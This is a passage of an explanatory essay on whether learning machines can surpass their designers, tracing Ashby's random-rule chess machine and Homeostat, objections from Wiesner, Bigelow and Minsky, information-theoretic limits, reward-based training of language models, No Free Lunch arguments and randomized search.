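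In Wiener's stricter sense, the doctrine would limit a machine to what its programmer knows, but Samuel's weights are a counterexample. The argument sounds powerful because people defend the doctrine in the generous sense, which is hard to deny, and then draw a conclusion that needs the strict one. Halpern comes close to making this distinction when he writes that robots will do exactly what we have told them to do, which is not necessarily what we want. He thinks the programmer or commander is responsible for what a robot does, even if that person would be horrified by it. That seems right, but the horror implies that the person had not foreseen what the robot would do.

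The doctrine holds much better for goals. Samuel fixed the sign of the piece advantage himself because it defined, in effect, which game the program was playing. With the sign reversed, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and more learning would only have made it better at losing them. Nothing in the procedure could have corrected this. Better weights make a machine better at pursuing whatever goal its makers set, which is also why Wiener's war machine is frightening.

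The claim also holds, more loosely, for the list of features in Samuel's checkers program. No choice of weights could make the program take into account something that none of its terms measured. Samuel could not program some of the concepts checkers experts seemed to use because, he admitted, he had been unable to define them. A later draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), describes the expert knowledge in the program as "filtered through this programmer" and says that this kind of learning soon approached a plateau.

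Even so, the list allowed about 22 billion different selections of sixteen terms from 38, without counting the possible weights. Some of Samuel's terms had little to do with ordinary checkers lore, and he had discovered them more or less by accident. He wanted the program to generate its own terms, but in 1959 he knew of no satisfactory way to do it. Seven years earlier, Ashby had suggested one possible way, which was to draw new rules from a random source.

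## How did Ashby propose to get past the designer's limit?

Ashby started by comparing a mediocre chess player with one who picks his moves at random. The mediocre player follows rules, such as never giving up a queen for a pawn. These rules prevent many blunders, but they also make him reject the winning move in the occasional position where giving up the queen wins the game. The random player has no such rule, so if he has thirty legal moves to choose from, he will make the winning move about once in thirty tries.

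He is still a terrible player, since he would manage ten such moves in a row only about once in 590 trillion attempts. So Ashby wanted a machine that took its rules, rather than its moves, from a random source and then found out by playing which rules were good.

### Rules from a random source

In the 1952 talk, which ashby.info lists as "Mechanical Chess Player", the machine begins by drawing transformations and valuations at random. A transformation is Ashby's word for a rule that turns a position into something the machine can rate or act on, and a valuation is the worth the machine gives to a position or transformation. The machine then plays, keeping the combination it used if it wins, or breaking it up and drawing again if it loses.

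A transformation might happen to count the machine's own pawns on squares of the enemy bishop's colour. If the machine also happened to value that count positively, it would be following Capablanca's advice without anyone programming it to. Far more often it would draw a useless rule, such as a bonus for keeping knights on the left side of the board.

The machine can therefore reach rules that its designer could never have written down. The designer still decides how it combines transformations. If none of its parts can refer to the colour of a square, it will never draw Capablanca's rule, however long it runs. Samuel's checkers program likewise could not use features that nobody had put on its list. But this limit is much looser than the one Ashby started with, since someone who knows the alphabet can set a machine to print every possible sonnet without being able to write a decent one.

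Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that chance has no advantage over listing the possibilities and going through them. A pack of 1,000 cards with one good card in it shows what he meant. If we turn the cards over one by one and never look at the same card twice, the good card is equally likely to be in any place, so the average number of looks is

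(1 + 2 + … + 1,000) / 1,000 = 500.5

If we draw a card at random, and put it back and shuffle after every failure, each look has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, so we need 1,000 looks on average. This takes about twice as long as a search that never repeats a card, because we look again at cards we have already seen.

Wiesner was right about the cards, but his point doesn't defeat Ashby's scheme. A machine that went through every possible rule in alphabetical order would also reach rules its designer had never thought of. The scheme needs a way to choose which rules to try that doesn't depend on the designer's opinion about chess, and an exhaustive list provides this as well as a random source does. Whether chance adds anything else, such as information, is a separate question.

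### Intelligence as selection

Ashby developed the idea in his 1956 paper on the intelligence amplifier. The bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists the paper in *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy. Chess was now a side issue, and Ashby now argued that people had never been short of new ideas.

In the paper, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he imagines a child who doodles the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols. If each could have been any of 50 letters and signs, there were 50¹³ possible doodles, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to write the equation in code. When air molecules collide, they turn left or right, and we could read each turn as a binary digit. Ashby calculated that the turns in a cubic centimetre of air would produce the code for the equation more than a hundred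 thousand times a second.

We don't learn trigonometry from the air because its random motion spells out cos²x + sin²x = 2 as often as cos²x + sin²x = 1. A child who knows no mathematics will likewise doodle the false equation as happily as the true one. When he learns some mathematics, he stops producing false equations and becomes, as Ashby put it, "not more but less productive". Ashby thought we wrongly admire geniuses for producing new ideas, which a kaleidoscope or the entrails of a sheep can supply in any number. In his view, geniuses are remarkable for how well they discard the bad ones.

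He described intelligence tests in the same way. In one, a tester shows a child a toy car, a dog and a shoe, then hides the dog under a cover and asks what is there. The child has to select "dog" from all the words he knows.

This describes what intelligence achieves better than how it works. A mathematician who finds a proof has in effect rejected an enormous number of strings of symbols without looking at most of them. Ashby said he wasn't inquiring into the "real" nature of intelligence and only wanted answers to problems. That is reasonable for someone building a machine, as long as the machine can reject the wrong answers in the time available.

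Ashby then took up the argument that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He wrote that medieval engineers must often have said something similar about strength. They knew about levers and pulleys, and that a machine worked by a man could not put out more work than he put in. Yet one man shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running.

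The stoker uses about ten joules of energy to lift a kilogram of coal by a metre, and burning it releases about 25 million. This breaks no law of physics, because energy is conserved in both steps. The two amounts are nearly unrelated, and he only has to bring the larger supply into action.

Ashby wanted to do the same with selection. A gardener who picks a sieve has selected the thing that will pick out the stones. The directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who then selects the staff. The man in Ashby's telephone example made a one-bit choice between two plumbers, which led his secretary to make a 15.6-bit selection from the directory. Ashby called a device that works like this a selection amplifier. It selects from a larger set than its designer did when he specified it.

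The comparison with coal answers the medieval engineer, but it doesn't explain where a chess machine would get its extra selection. The stoker's extra energy comes from the coal. The secretary's extra selection comes from a directory that somebody compiled, and if the telephone company had printed the wrong number beside Green's name, she would have rung the wrong house. A chess machine has no such directory, so it needs another way to tell good rules from bad ones. In Ashby's scheme, it can tell them apart only by the result of the game.

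In *Intelligence Amplification*, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff defines the process using two separate systems. One generates possible courses of action, and the other selects among them by a criterion that comes from outside. The two exchange information until the criterion is satisfied. The designer chooses the criterion and builds the machine but doesn't need to know the full range of possibilities. Krippendorff's example is a chess computer that may surpass its programmer by computing more alternatives, remembering its successes and failures better, and deciding faster. Ashby had ruled out two of these three kinds of advantage in 1952.

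### Selection by equilibrium

Ashby still had to explain how a machine could do the selecting without its designer's help. He proposed connecting two systems so that they could come to rest only when the problem was solved.

Ashby proposed connecting the system that needs putting right, *X*, to a selector, *S*. In his social example, *X* is the economy. One channel carries information from *X* to *S*, and another lets *S* make changes in *X*. The designer builds *S* to rest only when the information shows that *X* meets the conditions he wants. The whole can't be at rest unless both parts are, so *S* has what Ashby called a power of veto. If the limit is 100,000 unemployed and the economy settles at 300,000, *S* keeps disturbing it. *S* stops once the economy settles at, say, 80,000 and meets the other conditions too.

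Ashby had already built a machine that did this. In the Homeostat, *X* consisted of the four needles and four boxes of components that acted on one another, and *S* came to rest only when all four needles were stable at the centre. Ashby had given it about 300,000 combinations of settings for the boxes, taken from a table of random numbers. He hadn't worked out which of them would bring the needles back to the centre, and left the machine to find one. A bystander could alter the connections any way he liked, and the machine would start searching again.

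In *The Action of the Brain*, the philosopher Hajo Greif (2018) describes the process as Ashby's version of Darwinian evolution. When a variable passes its threshold, the machine enters a new random state, which corresponds to variation. The environment then determines whether that state lasts, which corresponds to natural selection. Ashby believed that living things become adapted only in this way.

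Alan Turing had seen early on that the method didn't need needles and boxes. In 1946, while working on a digital computer called the ACE, he wrote to Ashby that it could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". In the letter, which Greif quotes, Turing explained that the computer's design wouldn't have to change, because with suitable instructions it could model any other machine. He added that he had been hoping to make it do this.

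The Homeostat itself did nothing very difficult. It found settings that Ashby had not foreseen, but an engineer with a circuit diagram and enough patience could presumably have found some too. Nothing in the procedure made the next search shorter than the last, which may be why the engineers at the Macy conference kept asking Ashby in what sense the machine learned.

Ashby expected someone to object that all the variation reaching *X* came from *S*, and therefore from the designer who built *S*. He therefore proposed connecting *S* to a source of noise, such as a faulty vacuum tube. *S* lets the noise through to *X* until the conditions are met, then blocks it. The designer then supplies neither the settings nor a list of them.

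He also gave a short proof that the method works. Let *g(x)* be 1 when the state *x* of the system meets the conditions and 0 when it doesn't, and let *s* be the state of the selector. The selector follows this rule, whatever the noise happens to be:

- if *g(x)* = 0, *s* changes
- if *g(x)* = 1, *s* stays the same

Suppose the whole machine reaches some state (*x*\*, *s*\*) and stays there. If *g*(*x*\*) were 0, *s*\* would change, and the machine would not be staying there. So *g*(*x*\*) must be 1, which means any state in which the machine comes to rest is a solution.

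"With this theorem our problem is solved, at least in principle," Ashby wrote. He thought it showed that machines of this kind were not bounded by their designers' powers. The theorem does support him on one point, because the proof doesn't require the designer to be able to find *x*\* himself. He only has to be able to build the test *g*, so he must be able to recognize a solution or have a machine that recognizes it for him.

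But the theorem applies only if the machine comes to rest. If no society can satisfy all three of Ashby's conditions at once, the selector will go on disturbing people for ever. The proof also puts no limit on how long the machine may take. Suppose each trial independently has a probability *p* of success. The chance that the machine is still searching after *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the machine will almost certainly succeed eventually. But it needs 1/*p* trials on average, which is a billion billion if only one combination in a billion billion works.

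In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an influential early survey of the field, Marvin Minsky (1961) praised Ashby's discussion of search but was not convinced that his principle of ultrastability was useful. To Minsky, it seemed little more than the property of a machine "to search until something stops it", which is a blunt but fair summary of the theorem. Minsky thought that any problem with a reliable test for solutions was trivial in one sense, because a machine could try everything. But he estimated that a complete search of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices, and he thought that turning every particle in the galaxy into a fast computer would not help.

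### How long would it take?

Ashby expected people to say this and spent the second half of his paper on it. He imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. A machine that had to test whole combinations would have 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them to try. At one a second, this would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. Testing a million every microsecond would reduce that to about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which Ashby said is practically no change at all.

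Now suppose the machine can settle each component separately. It needs at most a hundred trials for each, or 100,000 in all. At one trial a second, it finishes in a little over a day.

Finding the right values for *n* components with *k* possible values each takes up to *kⁿ* trials if the components can only be tested together, but at most *kn* if each can be tested separately. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs no more than 40 tries. Without the clicks, the thief can't test each dial separately and may have to try all 10,000 combinations.

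Ashby thought social and economic problems would often click. Large systems tend to consist of parts that have little effect on one another, and many variables stay constant for long stretches. While a variable is constant, it passes on no changes, so the system temporarily splits into separate pieces that a machine could deal with one at a time. Ashby admitted that nobody had adequately explored how many real problems click.

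Ashby drew some encouragement from Shannon's work on telephone switching. Shannon had calculated how many parts a network of relays would need to be able to perform every possible function, and the number was impractically large. In practice relays worked very well, because the functions engineers wanted were much simpler than most of the possible ones. Minsky similarly observed that the average switching function of *n* variables needs about 2ⁿ contacts, but that people usually avoid needing so many because they build interesting machines out of functions they have already found useful.

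Ashby's own example of an economic problem is less encouraging. The machine has to find the best ratio of coal production to oil production, the right amount to invest each year in heavy industry, and the right difference between skilled and unskilled wages. Heavy industry burns coal and employs skilled workers, so the best value for each probably depends on the other two. Rules for judging chess positions also depend on each other. Capablanca's advice about pawns matters only when the opponent has a bishop, and a bishop's value depends on where the pawns are.

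The fastest possible search would repeatedly halve the possibilities, with the machine asking each time which half contained the answer. It would need only log₂ *N* questions to find one possibility among *N*. For Ashby's thousand components, this comes to 6,644 questions, or less than two hours at one a second. He called this lower limit "reassuringly low". But it is hard to see who could answer the questions, because anyone who could say which half of all possible chess rules contains the best one would already have to know a great deal about that rule.

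Ashby listed several ways of shortening a search that fall between these extremes. One was to search in a model instead of in the world. In the 1840s, Le Verrier and Adams used pencil, paper and mathematics to find what was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. In a few months they worked out where Neptune had to be, whereas searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. The method is useful when translating the problem into the model, searching there and translating the answer back takes less time than a direct search. But by Ashby's own figures, a search through 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations would still take too long if the model only made each trial faster.

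Laws and other fixed relations also help, because they rule out possibilities. A chair's four legs would have 24 independent ways of moving in total if they were separate, but joined together they have only six, so we need much less information to locate them.

Continuity helps in a different way. If a small change in a design changes its performance only slightly, the machine doesn't have to test every possibility. It can test a few designs, see which direction leads to improvement and go that way. Aircraft designers do this when they look for the best compromise between strength and lightness. They have a harder time near the speed of sound, where a small change can suddenly make a large difference.

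Ashby conceded that chess is badly discontinuous. If we slide a rook up a column one square at a time, the value of the position may change gradually and then jump, because on one square the rook gives checkmate or an enemy pawn can take it. He concluded that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain, since most natural problems are smoother. That may be true, but it is awkward for his earlier paper, which used chess to show that a machine could outplay its designer, because his method would be unusually slow at chess.

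The machine can also use what people already know. Ashby imagined 144 squares, 40 of them black, and a searcher trying to land on a black one. If the black squares are scattered at random, he needs about 3.6 tries on average. If he knows that they all lie in certain quarters of the board, he can move to another quarter after two white squares in a row, and the average falls to about 2.4.

Prior knowledge cuts the search time by a third in this small example, which is a modest saving, though it could save far more in a large one. It shortens a search by ruling out places to look, as the mediocre player's rule about his queen does. Ashby doesn't mention here that if the designer wrongly assumes a region is empty, the machine will never find what he missed there. His 1951 warning about eliminating wrong moves also applies to eliminating rules.

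### Which rule earned the win?

Suppose the chess machine wins a game using twenty random rules. Three of the rules may have been excellent, while the other seventeen did nothing or made its play worse. The 1952 scheme keeps the whole combination. If the machine loses its next game with a different combination, it breaks up that combination, even though one of the discarded rules may have been the best it will ever draw.

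Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess has a definite result, but the result depends on an enormous number of decisions inside the machine and doesn't show which ones deserve credit. He quoted Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" contained enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. If the three results are equally likely, a game provides about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3). Picking one of the 22 billion selections of terms open to Samuel's checkers program takes about 34 bits, so the program would need at least 22 games even if every result were as informative as possible.

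Real results are much less informative than that, because bad combinations often win. Suppose that one combination in a thousand is good enough to win 60 per cent of its games, and the others win half of theirs. The odds that a new combination is the good one are 1 to 999. After it wins a game, they are 1.2 to 999. The machine in Ashby's scheme decides after one game, but a combination would have to win 38 in a row before it was more likely than not to be the good one.

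We could divide the credit for a win equally among the decisions that led to it. If there were a million decisions, each would get a millionth of the reward, and after enough games the good decisions should earn more in total than the bad ones. Minsky said that this works only when the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines for which it works are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Ashby's fast search also needed this independence, because a machine can settle components one at a time only if it can tell that one is right while others are still wrong.

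Minsky's main example of failure was a program that a researcher named Friedberg had built to write other programs. It was about as close as anyone had come to testing random rules with feedback. The program generated 64 random instructions for a very simple imaginary computer, ran them, and checked whether they had carried out a task, such as combining two bits and putting the result in a particular place. After each success, it became more likely to use the same instructions in the same places again. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

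A blind search like the Homeostat's would therefore have beaten it easily. Minsky's explanation was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, so rewarding instructions individually makes little sense. An instruction that fetches a number is useful only if a later one does something with it. Friedberg's program also changed one instruction at a time, and most of these changes had no effect, while a few had a very large one. Minsky compared this kind of problem to a landscape of mesas, or flat-topped hills, where a climber taking small steps on flat ground can't tell which way is up.

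Friedberg's later improvements brought the program up to only slightly worse than chance. Minsky suspected that they helped only because they made the program's steps larger and so more random. The program had real success when the experimenters split a problem into parts and had it solve them in order, and this version used no rewards. Programs that vary and select computer code have since done far better than Friedberg's, with much richer ways of scoring what they produce.

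Ashby wrote that his method was formally very close to Darwin's, and he could have defended it by pointing out that evolution manages with variation and selection. Minsky had already considered this defense. He doubted that any machine could repeat the "fantastic exploratory processes" of evolution, and he noted that even evolution doesn't treat genes one by one. Sexual reproduction has special mechanisms for passing on groups of genes that work well together.

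His own remedy, which he shared with Newell, was to have the machine set itself smaller goals and reward the rules that helped it reach each one, so that it could learn before the end of the game. Samuel's program did something similar by comparing its own ratings, which let it learn at every move instead of once a game. Minsky also thought a machine would need carefully graded problems, beginning with some it could already solve.

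These remedies make learning much faster, but they also make it depend on the designer's judgment again, because somebody has to choose the smaller goals or the order of the problems. The expert of the 1890s, who preferred knights, might well have rewarded his machine every time it gave up a bishop for a knight. The machine would have learned to make that trade long before it had played enough games to show that he was wrong.

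## If chance carries no information, where does better judgment come from?

Ashby's scheme uses noise, but at the Macy conference Julian Bigelow told him that noise wouldn't help because Brownian movement, the jiggling of small particles as molecules hit them, does not add "one iota of information". The designer doesn't know the better rules for judging a chess position. If the noise doesn't contain them either, it is hard to see how a machine built from the two could acquire them.

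Bigelow was wrong by Shannon's measure, under which a thousand tosses of a fair coin carry 1,000 bits, as much as any thousand yes-or-no signals can. But those bits are all about how the coin fell, and Bigelow presumably meant information about chess, which needs a different measure. The mutual information of *X* and *W*, written *I(X;W)*, is the number of bits by which learning *X* reduces our uncertainty about *W*.

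Suppose that one of two rules is better and we have no idea which. Tossing a coin gives us no information about which it is. A master who picks the better rule nine times out of ten gives us 0.53 bits by naming one. If a clerk writes down the master's answer and gets it wrong one time in ten, his note gives us only 0.32 bits.

The data-processing inequality makes this general. If *Y* comes from *X* by any process, with or without chance in it, then

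I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Nothing we do to *X* can increase the information it carries about *W* unless we look at *W* again. So the clerk can't improve on the master, even with random noise from a vacuum tube.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set beside this a similar result about programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K(x)*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because nothing much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f(x)*, then

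K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where *c* is a fixed constant. One way to describe the output is to give the input and the program, so the output never needs a description much longer than those two together.

A noise source can raise this limit, because its output counts as part of the input, but that doesn't help much. A page of random letters takes longer to describe than Capablanca's advice about bishops but is less useful to a chess player.

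### The maker and the environment

The idea behind Bigelow's objection is much older than information theory. In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes took it as obvious that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. He found in his mind the idea of a perfect being, decided that he was too imperfect to have produced it, and concluded that God had put it there. The Argument from Design relies on the same principle.

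Ashby answered this question in a 1952 article for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. According to Conant's introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby argued that a machine can come to show more design than its designer put into it if it is built to use information from its own experience. The machine's true designer is then its builder together with the environment it gets information from.

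This answer keeps Descartes's principle but changes what counts as the cause. In Ashby's comparison, the father is only part of the cause of his son's skill at chess, because opponents have been correcting the boy for years. The data-processing inequality also allows for this, since it applies only until the machine observes *W* again, as happens in every tournament game.

This answer doesn't easily explain self-play. A chess machine that plays only against itself has no outside opponents to learn from, and its environment consists of the rules of chess, which its designer supplied. If such a machine improves, as Samuel's checkers program did in games between its two versions, Alpha and Beta, then either the outside world isn't the only source of better judgment, or the accounting of information omits something.

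### What a result can tell a machine

In his 1956 paper, Ashby described how information is supplied. One person goes through a set of *N* objects while another, who can recognize the right one, calls out "reject, reject, reject, accept". We can calculate how much information each call carries.

With Wiesner's pack of 1,000 cards, the first "reject" carries only log₂(1,000/999), or 0.0014 bits, because it rules out just one card. Later rejections carry more because each rules out a larger share of the cards that are left. By the time we find the good card, the calls add up to log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, wherever it was in the pack, and none of that information comes from the shuffling.

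A game that a machine can only win or lose gives it at most one bit. It gets less if it could have guessed the result. With a probability *p* of winning, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when *p* is a half, but only 0.08 bits when the machine wins 99 games in 100. A machine therefore learns most from an opponent that beats it about half the time, which self-play always provides.

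Language models now learn from results of this kind. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems. The model tried each problem 32 times, and the only signal was whether its answer was correct. At one bit per attempt, the training supplied at most about 320,000 bits. Training a correction of about three million numbers, while leaving the model's original eight billion unchanged, worked as well as training all eight billion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, learned to reason from 5.3 million attempts, which by the same count supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

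Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, training a correction of only 13 numbers, or 208 bits, on top of a model with 7.6 billion. They report that training the correction on right-or-wrong signals raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent, while training 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83 per cent.

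The 15-point gain may overstate the method's effect, because the paper elsewhere cites other researchers' score of 88 per cent for the untrained model on the same problems. The result on harder material is more convincing. Across six tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40 per cent to 50, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.

Morris and colleagues explain why this works in a way that comes close to Bigelow's objection. For each problem, the model produces several partly random solutions, which contain a great deal of information in Shannon's sense. They say that none of this information helps the model improve at the task without the reward. With *k* attempts at a problem, the useful part is at most *k* bits. Worked solutions contain far more information, but they don't show which of their features made them correct, so the model has to learn the author's phrasing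 along with the algebra.

A model cannot learn mathematics from 208 bits alone. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that calls itself speculative, argues that the model had already absorbed an enormous amount of text, so the correction only had to pick out a better way of using it. A few well-aimed bits can move a model a short distance in exactly the right direction, but they could not teach it a language. A program that starts from nothing has to learn everything from its results, which the essay gives as the reason such programs needed so many games.

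### Working out what is already fixed

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Anyone who knows the number has complete information, in Shannon's sense, about those primes, because no other pair has that product. Most people still couldn't name them right away, but they could find them by dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until they reached the 23rd prime, 83, which gives 97.

A quicker way is to notice that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so that

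8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

The person who sees this was given no information that the other person lacked. He found an easier way to reach an answer that was already determined. Multiplying 83 by 97 is easy for anyone. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, factoring their product is so much harder than multiplying them that much of the world's encryption has depended on the difference.

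Chess is like the example of 8,051. Its rules, like those of checkers, already fix the value of every position, so there is nothing left to learn about it in Shannon's sense. His theory treats anyone who has read the rules as knowing all those values. The data-processing inequality relies on this assumption, which Turing had warned against in 1950.

When the machine in the locked room plays itself, each result follows from the rules and its own choices. An observer with unlimited time could have predicted every result, but the machine couldn't, so the results still give it new information.

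This also changes how we should read Ashby's answer to Descartes. A machine that manages an economy needs information from its environment, because it can't work out this year's coal production just by thinking. A chess machine mostly needs time, because its designer has already given it everything that determines which rules of judgment are best, even without knowing which rules those were.

### Information for a reasoner with limited time

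Finzi and colleagues set out to measure information as it appears to someone who can't work everything out. They start from the problem of compressing data. One way is to write a program that predicts the data as well as possible, then record whatever it fails to predict. A longer program may predict better and leave less to record. For data *X* and a time limit *T*, they look among the programs *P* that run within the limit for the one that makes this total smallest:

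|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |*P*| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average length of the record. The length of the winning program is the data's "epiplexity", their name for the structure that a reasoner with that much time can extract. The average length of the record is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to that reasoner.

Under these definitions, a fixed calculation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a much longer string, which nobody without the key can tell from coin tosses in a reasonable time. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the string still has only 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure, but nearly all of the million bits are unpredictable to an observer with limited time. Finzi and colleagues prove this on the usual assumption that such generators exist. They also prove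 that the string contains almost no structure, so this kind of new information wouldn't help anyone play chess.

To see when calculation produces something worth learning, they used cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells, and a rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. They ran some of these for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained networks to predict the last row from the first.

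Under rule 15, the networks soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly with more computing power and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run. Computation can evidently turn a simple rule into something with a lot to learn in it, but running a machine for a long time doesn't guarantee that.

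Their chess experiment is closer to Ashby's subject. They trained networks on a large collection of recorded games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which the network could work out by following the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the network had to infer how the players might have got there. Both formats contain the same information in Shannon's sense, but they estimated that the second, harder one had higher epiplexity.

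They then gave networks trained each way 50,000 further examples and had them rate which side stood better in a position, and by how much, on a nine-step scale taken from a strong chess program. The networks trained on the harder order were clearly more accurate, though the two groups did equally well on chess puzzles. Judgment improved because the networks had to do more work on the same games.

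Bigelow also told Ashby that analysis and strategy are the same thing, and a further test bears on that claim. Networks had to predict a row of cells after 64 steps of rule 54. Some predicted it directly, while others wrote out the row every four steps along the way. With little computing, the direct networks did better, and they seem to have relied on learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, probably because they could then run the rule itself.

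Bigelow was right, then, about a player with unlimited time, because a very short program could play perfect chess by working out every line to the end. A player with less time needs to know a lot about bishops and pawns, and that knowledge takes up far more room than the rules do. Finzi and colleagues use this to explain why AlphaZero's network holds tens of millions of numbers although the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes.

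The explanation seems right, but the theory behind it proves little so far. The theorem on structure guarantees only a small amount, which grows with the logarithm of the size of the data. The evidence for larger amounts comes from training networks, and the simpler of the two estimation methods isn't rigorous. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract but, like Ashby's bits, doesn't measure whether it is useful.

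Other researchers have begun to apply the idea to machines that set their own exercises. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that such a machine can keep improving only while its exercises contain structure it can learn but hasn't learned yet. Exercises that are too easy resemble rule 15, and those too hard for the machine's size and available time look like noise to it.

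### No free lunch

Some people also argue that search can't produce anything new, however long it runs. Their arguments start from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. *Intelligent Design and No Free Lunch Theorem*, a university handout, explains that all search methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well when averaged over every possible function for scoring what they find.

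An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens any two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help, because whatever it held, each of the other two holds a prize in exactly half of the remaining arrangements.

If chess were like this, an extra queen would help in half of all new positions and hurt in the rest, so a machine that had learned from a million positions would judge the next one no better than a coin flip.

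William Dembski, a mathematician who argues that living things show intelligent design, used the theorem to argue against Darwinian evolution. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), a post on the pro-evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, summarizes his argument that if evolutionary searches work, somebody must have designed the function that scores them. The same argument, applied against Ashby, would imply that a machine's success only shows how much its designer had already put into it.

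Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later made the argument more exact. If a blind search succeeds with probability *p* and a better one with probability *q*, they call log₂(*q*/*p*) the "active information" in the better search. Looking at one card in Wiesner's pack succeeds one time in 1,000, so a method that succeeded half the time would contain log₂ 500, or about nine bits, of active information.

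They then ask where the better method came from. If the methods we might have chosen succeed with probability *p* on average, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can succeed with probability *q* or better, since otherwise the average would be higher. Here that fraction is one in 500. Picking such a method blindly takes nine bits of luck, exactly as much as the method saves. They conclude that search moves information around but never creates it.

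The arithmetic is correct, but the average gives every possible scoring function equal weight. That is a very strong claim about the world, though it may look like a modest admission of ignorance. It implies that an animal with one small mutation is no likelier to survive than a random string of genes. *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, by the mathematical statistician Häggström, examined the assumptions Dembski needed and found his argument irrelevant to evolutionary biology. When Dembski and Marks tried to refute him, Häggström replied that a uniform distribution is a model assumption, as the title of The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007) puts it.

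The biologist Joe Felsenstein and Tom English explained why the world isn't like that. In ordinary physics, things that are far apart usually have little effect on one another, so a small change tends to have small consequences. According to The Panda's Thumb, Winston Ewert, writing for the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, agreed that this would make the scores somewhat smoother and so supply some active information. Ashby made much the same point in 1956, writing that continuity had helped evolution and that every stockbreeder knew its benefit.

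One can still ask why physics produces such regularities, but the question is no longer an objection to Ashby. His designer only has to build a machine that can use the regularities of chess, without supplying them himself. For instance, even a very weak player could assume that similar positions usually have similar values, and build a machine that relies on this.

The theorem is still a useful warning that no learning method is good at everything, and that one that assumes the wrong regularities can do worse than guessing. An example is the machine that is rewarded every time it trades a bishop for a knight.

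Another post, *Intelligent Design explained* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006), argues that the theorem should make us think better of random search. If we want something in the best one per cent, the chance that *n* random tries all miss is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one in twenty after 299 tries. That number is the same whether there are a thousand possibilities or a billion billion.

A rule in the best one per cent might still be useless, because nearly all of the chess rules that Ashby's machine could draw are useless. To be equally confident of finding a one-in-a-billion rule, we would need about three billion tries.

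### What chance is good for

Wiesner's cards show that randomness can protect a search from someone who knows its order. Going through the pack in order takes 500.5 looks on average, but only if the good card is equally likely to be anywhere. Someone who knows our order can put the good card at the bottom, and then we need 1,000 looks every time. If we shuffle first and then go through without repeating a card, the average is 500.5 however he arranged the pack. Shuffling gives us no information about where the card is, but it makes our order independent of his.

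Programmers use the same trick when they sort lists. A method called quicksort picks one item, puts everything smaller on one side and everything larger on the other, and then sorts each side the same way. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, all the other items end up on one side each time, and sorting 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons. If it picks at random, it takes about 11,000 on average for any list of 1,000 different items.

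In his 2008 essay *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky argued that this kind of success is never really due to the randomness. If we know that a fixed method is so bad that a random one beats it, we should be able to use that knowledge to build a fixed method that beats both. For example, once we know that sorted lists cause the trouble for quicksort, we can always pick the middle item, and a sorted list of 1,000 then takes only about 8,000 comparisons. This result supports Yudkowsky's argument, and so does Savage's reply to MacKay, at least in this case.

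But someone who knows that we always pick the middle item can arrange a list that makes this just as slow as before. He can't do that if he can't predict which item we'll pick. Using what we know works better than choosing at random only if our knowledge is about the problem we're solving.

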